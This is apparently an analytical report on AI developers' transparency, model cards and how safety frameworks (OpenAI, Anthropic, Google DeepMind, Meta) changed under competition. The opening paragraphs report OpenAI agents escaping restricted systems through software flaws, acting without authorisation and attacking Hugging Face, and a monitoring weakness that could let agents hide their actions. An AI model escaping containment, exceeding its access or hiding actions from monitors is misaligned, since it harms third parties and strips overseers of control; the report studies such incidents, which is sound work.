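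During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

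On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

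## Model cards and other disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest study of what developers disclose about their foundation models, or general-purpose AI models. Its ranking looks very different from the ratings of safety frameworks. IBM, which was missing from METR's count of published frameworks, is first by a wide margin. Anthropic is fourth and OpenAI seventh.

### How the index scores companies

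*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. A company earns a point for disclosing a fact, however good or bad the fact is, so reporting that training used a large amount of water earns the same point as reporting a small amount.

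For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to report on their most important model. Seven agreed (30%, down from 74% the year before), according to CRFM's website. The researchers wrote reports on six more companies from public documents, using an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers then marked each of the 1,300 answers separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies saw their marks before publication and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

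The table gives every company's score. The columns on data and computing and on risks and safeguards convert the study's published percentages into marks.

| Developer | Sells mainly to | Model weights | Total (of 100) | Data and computing (of 26) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Risk results published at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | businesses | open | 95 | 26 | 9 | yes |
| Writer | businesses | closed | 72 | 18 | 4 | no |
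| AI21 Labs | businesses | open | 66 | 13 | 6 | yes |
| Anthropic* | both | closed | 46 | 3 | 7 | yes |
| Google | both | closed | 41 | 5 | 3 | no |
| Amazon | businesses | closed | 39 | 3 | 5 | no |
| OpenAI | both | closed | 35 | 1 | 7 | yes |
| DeepSeek* | both | open | 32 | 7 | 2 | no |
| Meta | consumers | open | 31 | 7 | 1 | no |
| Alibaba* | both | open | 26 | 4 | 0 | no |
| Mistral* | both | closed | 18 | 0 | 1 | no |
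| Midjourney* | consumers | closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | no |
| xAI* | both | closed | 14 | 1 | 0 | no |

*An asterisk marks a company whose report the researchers wrote. "Open" weights are those that anyone can download.*

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a company filling in the form can disclose things it had never published. Anthropic might have scored well above 46 if it had written its own report. But the companies that took part also seem to be somewhat more open in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the rest.

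### Why the largest developers are in the middle

Wan and colleagues scored five of the six Frontier Model Forum members, since Microsoft declined to take part. The five scored between 31 and 46 and ranked between fourth and ninth, with DeepSeek the only other company in that range. (The study's text ranks Meta eighth, but in the final scores DeepSeek is one point ahead of Meta.) If the 13 companies were ranked at random, these five would fall this close together about 3% of the time.

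Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking very high. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. The bunching resembles middle-status conformity, except that these companies are among the most prominent in the industry. xAI does not fit Wan and colleagues' explanation well. It is also well known but tied for last place, so visibility alone does not lead a company to avoid a low rank.

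The members also disclosed different things despite their similar totals. Anthropic earned seven of the ten marks on risks and safeguards but only three of the 26 on data and computing, while Meta earned one of the ten and seven of the 26. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google did so on 82, but Meta matched none of the other four on more than 68. Two companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals would agree on about 51 indicators if their choices were unrelated. Any two companies will agree on more than that, however, because some facts are easy for everyone to disclose.

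The companies in each of the two closest pairs also have similar businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are start-ups that depend on their own models, while Amazon and Google are large companies with cloud-computing divisions. This fits the idea that firms in similar positions make similar disclosures better than the idea that stronger firms disclose more.

Company size makes little difference to the total scores. The six companies that Wan and colleagues class as established average 41 in the final scores, and the seven start-ups average 40. Wan and colleagues report a wider gap in their text, 46.4 to 35.6, which does not match those scores. Without IBM, the established companies average only 30.

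### Trade secrets and business customers

The index differs from the safety ratings less than its top three places suggest. Eight of its companies also appear in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and the two rankings of those eight have a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which neither of the safety ratings covers. On risks and safeguards alone, only IBM ranks above Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two rank lower overall mainly because of their scores on data and computing, the areas where a leading developer has the most reason to keep information from its rivals.

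Some developers say they withhold information for competitive reasons. For 27 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and it was protecting its competitive advantages. Google refused to publish how much computing it had used because the figure "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also feared that outsiders could combine such figures to reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders estimate took the most computing to train.

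Fear of lawsuits could explain some of the same omissions. Several developers face copyright cases over their training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. But a developer worried only about lawsuits could still publish its computing figures. Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the nine marks for computing, so lawsuits are at most part of the explanation. Companies may also use the need for secrecy as an excuse. Anthropic and Google both cited security or commercial risks elsewhere, yet each explained how it protects its model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the mark for that item.

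Companies that sell to businesses have the opposite incentive. A bank or hospital that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks, and may want to know what data went into it. IBM advertises its models on this basis. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven with both kinds of customer and 23 for the two that sell to consumers. The classification is crude because it depends on whether a company offers a mobile app and direct access to its model for programmers. Anthropic therefore counts as having both kinds of customer, even though a few large corporate buyers supply much of its revenue.

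IBM sells to businesses and may also have fewer secrets worth keeping, so its case does not show which matters more. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what a model cost. IBM estimated $10 million for Granite 3 8B, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Amazon also sells its models to businesses, but it discloses hardly more about data and computing than Anthropic or OpenAI. Having business customers therefore does not seem to be enough to make a company open when it is competing with the largest developers.

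Refusals to take part further weaken the evidence about business customers. Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all have large business markets, declined, and one unnamed company said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that focus on enterprises. If the more secretive sellers to businesses were the ones that declined, the average of 68 is too high.

Mistral is harder to explain, because it is a challenger with less to protect than OpenAI or Google, yet it scored zero for both data and computing. Its total fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, when the researchers scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are closed, instead of an openly downloadable model. Mistral had also written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so part of the fall may be due to the method. When Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, it objected that the assessment did not suit its approach to developing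 open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection does not apply to Medium 3, which is not open. A simpler explanation is that challengers also have trade secrets, and a small company may guard its methods closely because it has few other advantages.

Meta's low score fits the explanation based on customers, since Meta's products are mainly for consumers, but trade secrets explain little of its decline. Of the 29 points Meta lost between 2024 and 2025, only eight were for data, computing and other inputs. The rest were for information about the model and its use. For example, Meta published a list of the kinds of behaviour it permitted and prohibited in Llama 2, but published no equivalent for Llama 4. A rival could learn little of technical value from such a list.

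The two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reverse the leaders' pattern. Both let anyone download their models, so they have little reason to hide how the models are built, and each earned three of the four marks for basic information about the model. DeepSeek also came third for disclosures about computing. But neither company earned any of the 19 marks for how people use the model, what effects it has and how the company monitors it after release. Developers often cannot see what happens to downloaded copies, but this only partly excuses the two companies, because both also run their own apps and IBM earned most of these marks with an open model. A Chinese-speaking researcher searched for documents in Chinese, but Wan and colleagues accept that they may still have missed some.

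Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good explanation for what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold about how they make their models. It is a much weaker explanation for omissions in the bottom half of the ranking, where companies leave out facts that would be of little use to a competitor.

### The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced the first edition of the index, which covered ten companies. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. The average rose to 58 in 2024, when the index covered 14 companies, and fell to 41 in 2025.

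Much of the later fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from 55 to 49, about a third of the overall 17-point drop. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 22. The indicators also became harder to meet. The researchers kept nine of the original 100 unchanged, replaced 55 and revised the rest. A company once earned a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

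The rise in 2024 was also partly due to a change in method. The researchers gathered public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
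| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Rank within this group is more informative than the scores, because the same changes in method affected most of the six. Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and are now last and second to last. They lost some of their points because they actually disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It had also described in some detail how reviewers and automated systems caught people misusing GPT-4, but its card for o3, a 2025 model, covered enforcement much more briefly.

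Wan and colleagues connect these withdrawals with AI's change from a research field to a commercial market. The timing fits, but a growing market puts pressure on every developer, so it cannot explain why IBM's score rose by 31 points while Meta's fell by 29. The two were four points apart in 2024.

There is no sign yet of a 2026 edition. The Brazilian business magazine Exame still presented the third edition as current on 13 October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*.

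### Late and missing documents

A rater who scores a model months after its release may give full marks to a model card that was published late, although customers and outside researchers had to do without it while the model was already in use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by some of the index's researchers, reports that Google was significantly late with both the model card and the technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, the longer document in which developers usually explain how they built and tested a model.

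Google and Meta both had the staff and money to finish these documents, so a lack of resources is an unlikely explanation. But two prominent cases are not enough to tell whether large developers are late more often than small ones. Lawmakers and journalists watch Google closely but could easily miss a small developer's late card.

The transparency index offers broader evidence, because two of its indicators require a company to publish test results when it releases a model. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities in time, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs did so for risks. Two of these four are clear leaders in AI and two are much smaller competitors, so prompt publication of risk results does not follow market position in any simple way. It does not follow Forum membership either, since Forum members Amazon, Google and Meta did not publish theirs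 in time.

Nearly every company had its ability tests ready in time, so haste could explain the missing risk results only if companies gave them lower priority than other work. Wan and colleagues offer a commercial reason, which is that good results on ability tests help to sell a model, while risk results could help customers to sue. There may also be an innocent reason, since some risk tests need outside specialists who can start only when the model is nearly finished.

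To find out whether competition delays model cards, a researcher would need the release date and card date of every major model, including those whose cards caused no complaint. The delay should grow after a rival's release if companies are hurrying to keep up, but stay about the same in busy and quiet months if each company is following its own habits. The researcher would also need a rule for whether a preview counts as a release, because a company could call a widely available model experimental and hold back its card until the final version.

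Image and video generators often lack model cards. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a check of public documents for 14 widely used generators, with a focus on risks to children. Midjourney, Pika, Luma and xAI's Grok Imagine had no public card. Among the systems that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. A company without a card may still have safeguards. xAI had published documentation for its text model Grok 4.1 but no card for Grok Imagine, so a rating of a company's main text model can be a poor guide to its other products.

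### The safety content of model cards

Even cards published on time are difficult to compare. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for better system cards, notes that companies use different sections, measurements and lists of risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) illustrates this with recent models from five developers. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 described the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk, cybersecurity and deception. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists manipulation. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 gave more attention to environmental impact and to how customers can adapt the model.

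These differences partly match the companies' businesses. Meta's users can download and modify Llama, so they need advice on adapting it, while OpenAI keeps control of GPT-5 and can describe protections built into its own service. Five documents are too few to show whether the differences come from the companies' businesses or their usual writing styles. Of the 100 model cards the same project checked, more than 90% covered technical subjects, but fewer than half covered many of the subjects most important for safety.

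A larger study found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its card discusses safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety. The researchers counted words in the cards from a list of risks by NIST, the American standards agency. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts.

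Who developed the model mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up nearly a fifth of the 500, tended to contain few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards and licences do not mention it, so someone who downloads a model may never learn that the policy exists.

Counting words is a rough method because a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can score as well as a test result. Chae and colleagues found that cards often contain such warnings without saying how anyone tested the model. Meta does well on this measure and badly on the transparency index's risk indicators, which suggests that its cards mention dangers more often than they report evidence about them. Downloads measure a single model's popularity, so they cannot rule out a link between safety disclosure and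 the developer's revenue or overall standing. They are still evidence against the idea that a large audience alone leads developers to publish fuller safety information, at least for models that anyone can download.

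## How safety frameworks changed as competition grew

Successive versions of one company's framework are easier to compare than the frameworks of different companies, because home country, customers and products vary much less between versions than between companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near a danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios adds that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with serious worries about AI, so they may have been quick to see a retreat. The frameworks mostly support the reviewers' conclusion, but the revisions also added requirements, and Google DeepMind reversed one loosening seven months after introducing it.

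### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) not to release any model whose danger it rated above "medium" after accounting for safeguards. It replaced this rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, or a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

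The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds, but the provision about rivals was new. Under the new version, the developer rates what a model can do without safeguards, then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A model that was dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them could go on sale under either version.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The 2023 text had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for severe harm, and finds it unconvincing. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models. A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI published its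 *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European rules, and included a section on harmful manipulation.

Other parts of the 2025 revision were stricter. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened its requirements for sufficiently minimizing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from an online forum, welcomes the attention to models used inside the company that might act against its wishes. It objects, however, that OpenAI did not state how certain it must be that its safeguards work, and that this makes the framework less of a commitment.

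OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules again, after its models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new Preparedness Framework, so in this case the company seems to have changed its practice before its written framework.

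### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind first loosened its framework and then partly reversed the change. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the British nonprofit GovAI, compares the framework's three versions. The first, from 2024, did not make safeguards depend on rivals. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence from version 3.0, from September 2025, which has a narrower exception that lets the company lower security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Google DeepMind also kept a general statement that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

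The "critical" threshold in Meta's first framework, from February 2025, already depended on other companies' models. A Meta model reaches it only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that could not happen without it. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's may no longer count as critical. Such a rule can weaken in practice while its wording stays the same, so a study of revisions alone would miss the change. The index's reviewers also count Meta among the companies that later weakened their pause promises.

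xAI revised its framework between February and August 2025, and the ratings are a poor guide to what the revision did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), published that July, gave xAI 57% for stating how much risk it would accept. Meta came next with 24%, and Anthropic got 7%. xAI's overall score for risk analysis was 31% at that point, and it was only 21% in the later study by Stelling and colleagues. But OpenAI's score on the same dimension fell from 34% to 28% and Meta's from 36% to 27%, although Williams and colleagues list no new version of either framework in that period. Stricter marking could therefore explain much of xAI's fall.

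### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes its statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. The second version, in October 2024, was looser in some respects. Anthropic extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval made teams concentrate on frequent tests. A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently also no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

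Version 3.0, the rewrite of 24 February 2026, went much further. The table compares it with version 2.2 of May 2025, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Williams and Freund's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
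| Existing safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required for more dangerous future models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the level of a junior researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Included | Removed |
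| Overall risk assessment | No regular public report | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Broad standards for later levels | A detailed public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

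This leaves out cases where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. It also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Under version 2.2, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was pushing ahead without equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises no delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals, and it expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

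Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk from AI. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

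Williams and Freund report another reason, less related to rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is plausible, although when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards before it had established that the model needed them.

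Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favorably. They thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic would probably not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports for also covering some models used only internally. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the added reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4 and still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

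### New commitments since October 2026

Anthropic has mostly added commitments since October. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed a goal due in January 2027. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal. On 19 October it announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

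Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps the company was taking. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

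OpenAI has proposed rules for the whole industry. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor AI behaviour better, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later OpenAI called for developers to prove their safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not promised to follow these rules if other developers do not.

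### How competitor clauses work

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard or a pause because of what its rivals have released or are doing. Most such clauses rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in some baseline. The baseline could be a person working without AI, the technology of a particular year, the company's previous model or a rival's model. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than total risk, because a tester can compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model.

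Whether a rival's release affects OpenAI's assessment of its own model depends on the baseline. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools of 2021, which a new release cannot change. Its competitor clause compares the model with whatever is already available. When a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the baseline risk rises, so OpenAI's model appears to add less risk even though the model itself is the same.

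Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit clauses of this kind at six developers in October 2025.

| Developer | First version | Version in force in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting the government | Could lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | 2023: no clause | Could lower safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
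| Google DeepMind | 2024: no clause | Could lower security for a model no more capable than less secure public models |
| Meta | 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if it uniquely enables a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Compares a model with other available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | 2025 | Compares a model with public research and existing tools |

These six developers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. GovAI counted thirteen companies and laboratories with frameworks, one more than METR because it included Shanghai AI Lab. If six of the thirteen had such clauses at random, the chance that they would be the six Forum members is 1 in 1,716. The evidence for Microsoft and Amazon is weak, since neither mentions competitors directly. Without them, the chance that the other four would all be members is still only about 2%.

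Membership in the Frontier Model Forum explains this pattern better than capability does. xAI was one of the five most capable developers in SaferAI's study, but Williams and colleagues did not list it. Forum members may have picked up the idea from one another, since the Forum has advised that frameworks are especially valuable for dangers where a model adds risk beyond existing tools. The Forum has also warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

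To use a competitor clause properly, a company must establish that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not add much to the total risk. All three are hard to establish. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals also have good reasons to keep some of their safeguards secret. OpenAI's perplexity proposal might eventually help with comparing capabilities, but other developers cannot repeat the tests behind its published figures because they were run on OpenAI's private code.

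### How three firms can lower standards together

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each receive 1,000 requests a year from people who want to build a weapon. All three block 99% of these requests, so ten get through at each company and 30 in total. If C then releases a model that blocks only 90%, 100 requests get through at C and the total rises to 120.

A and B both have competitor clauses that allow them to weaken their safeguards as long as they stay stricter than C and do not "meaningfully" increase the total risk. They take "meaningfully" to mean by more than 10%. A starts by blocking 98% instead of 99%. Ten more requests get through, and the total rises from 120 to 130, an increase of 8.3%. B then does the same, and the total rises from 130 to 140, an increase of only 7.7%.

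Each further step lets through another ten requests, but the total keeps growing, so each step looks smaller than the last. The final step increases the total by only 3.7%. After eight steps each, A and B block 91%, which is still stricter than C, but 280 requests a year get through. That is more than twice as many as after C's release and more than nine times as many as at the start.

A fixed baseline would have prevented this. If A and B had measured every increase against the original 30 requests, the limit would have been 33, which C's release had already far exceeded. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this problem and finds that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use.

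A mistake can start the same process even if no rival is careless. If A wrongly believes that C blocks 90% when it still blocks 99%, A will think its first step raises the total by 8.3%. The step actually raises the total from 30 to 40, or by a third.

The example assumes that attackers stay with the model they already use. If all 3,000 requests went to C because it was the least strict, 300 would get through whatever A and B did, and their weaker safeguards would do no harm. If only half of A's and B's attackers switched, C would receive 2,000 requests. In total, 210 requests would get through if A and B blocked 99%, and 290 if they blocked 91%. The competitor clause is harmless only if nearly every attacker knows which model is the least strict and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is generally true and add that an attacker might get more help from two weakly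 protected models than from one.

The argument about switching does not apply to accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless chatbot harms its own users as well. Similarly, if each careless model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having two roughly doubles the chance that one will escape.

OpenAI's clause partly protects against a gradual decline. The company must rigorously confirm what its rival has done, announce any change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Public announcements would make each step visible, but in the example, the requirement to stay stricter than the rival stopped A and B only when they were almost as lax as C.

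Anthropic's newer promise, to be careful if all its serious competitors are, creates a different problem. If three competitors all made that promise, they could keep it by all being strict or all being lax. If one refused to be strict, the promise would no longer bind the other two.

### Does a fixed threshold bind only the careful firm?

The best defence of competitor clauses is that an unconditional promise to pause restrains only the companies that would keep it. On this view, a careless developer would make no such promise or ignore it, then take the lead while the careful one paused, which would shift influence to the people least likely to use it well.

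Some of the evidence supports this. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers describe major steps such as pausing with phrases like "may consider", so a company with a firm promise would be bound more tightly than its rivals. But Anthropic's old promise was never fully unconditional, because a footnote in version 2.2 contained a competitor clause. Anthropic could have used that exception if the feared situation arose, and it wrote in the new policy that this had not yet happened.

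The defence also depends on how far a delay would set a company back. Anthropic argues that falling behind would end its ability to do safety research, but a company can fall a few weeks behind and still be near the front. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei himself accepts that a developer can set a good example from second place. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's delay that November also suggest that leading developers can stop for short periods without losing too much ground. But both companies stopped by choice and for a limited time, which is much less risky than promising in advance to stop for as long as the safety work takes.

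Companies that believe unilateral promises do not work should press hard for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less of this than it should have, given its own argument. Amodei's proposals for legislation partly answer that criticism. OpenAI's call for common thresholds also fits the defence that unilateral promises do not work, though a market leader may also support shared limits to hold back a rival that is catching up.

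The defence is therefore convincing for very long pauses but much weaker for safeguards that impose little burden. Anthropic's rewrite mostly fits this distinction, since the company kept the protections it already had. But Williams and Freund point out that it could have made more unconditional promises without much added burden, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

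### Position, competition, learning or legal risk

The timing of the revisions does not fit a simple link with market position. Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, when its revenue was rising fast but had not yet overtaken OpenAI's. It had already widened its competitor clause in October 2024, when it was far smaller. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, while its revenue was still higher than Anthropic's. Companies in different positions loosened their frameworks, so growing rich cannot be the only reason.

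Closer competition explains more of these changes. All six developers introduced or widened a competitor clause between October 2024 and April 2025, which suggests a common cause. However, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so they had no earlier version to loosen. Anthropic and its executives cited competition directly, and Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead closely resembles the race model, in which a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. The main difficulty for this explanation is that Google DeepMind removed its broadest competitor clause in September 2025, although there is little reason to think competition had eased by then.

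Experience explains some of the smaller changes. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after trying a shorter one, and it gave up detailed lists of future safeguards because it had found them too rigid. These changes would have made sense even without rivals. Experience explains the new rules on pausing less well, because Anthropic had never had to pause under the old ones.

Legal risk could push companies toward weaker or stronger commitments. Courts and regulators can hold a company to a firm promise, so companies may prefer vaguer language. But Williams and colleagues argue that weakening a safeguard can also increase a company's liability, because the original safeguard shows that the company knew about the danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced their competitor clauses before California passed its AI safety law in September 2025, so that law cannot have prompted them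 directly, though both companies may have expected new rules. Legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to bring manipulation back into its published policies.

Researchers could learn more about why safety frameworks changed by comparing individual provisions than whole documents. If competition is the cause, companies are likely to loosen the provisions that could delay a release and leave the others alone. If they are worried about lawsuits, they are likely to make firm promises vaguer throughout the text, including promises that are very easy to keep. If they are learning from experience, they are likely to change rules they have tried, tightening some and loosening others.

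Anthropic's rewrite fits the first pattern best. It dropped the pause and the most expensive security requirements, kept its existing safeguards, and made firm new promises about reporting. The removal of radiological and nuclear risks does not obviously fit that pattern, and Anthropic did not explain it in the policy.

Even this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a closer race from that of a change in Anthropic's own position, because a company has more to lose by pausing both when rivals are close and when its revenue is larger. Developers outside the race for the most capable model, such as Cohere and Naver, would help to separate the two, because they could grow quickly without coming near the lead. If they loosened provisions that might delay their own releases once their revenue grew, this would suggest an effect of position. If they grew and kept those provisions while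 the leading developers loosened theirs, a closer race would be the better explanation.

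## Documents written for regulators and investors

Larger developers may publish more about safety because the law requires it of them and not of smaller ones. Regulators, courts and investors can also penalise a company for what it writes, which affects how firmly it words its promises. Both pressures can be mistaken for an effect of market position.

### Who has to publish what

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

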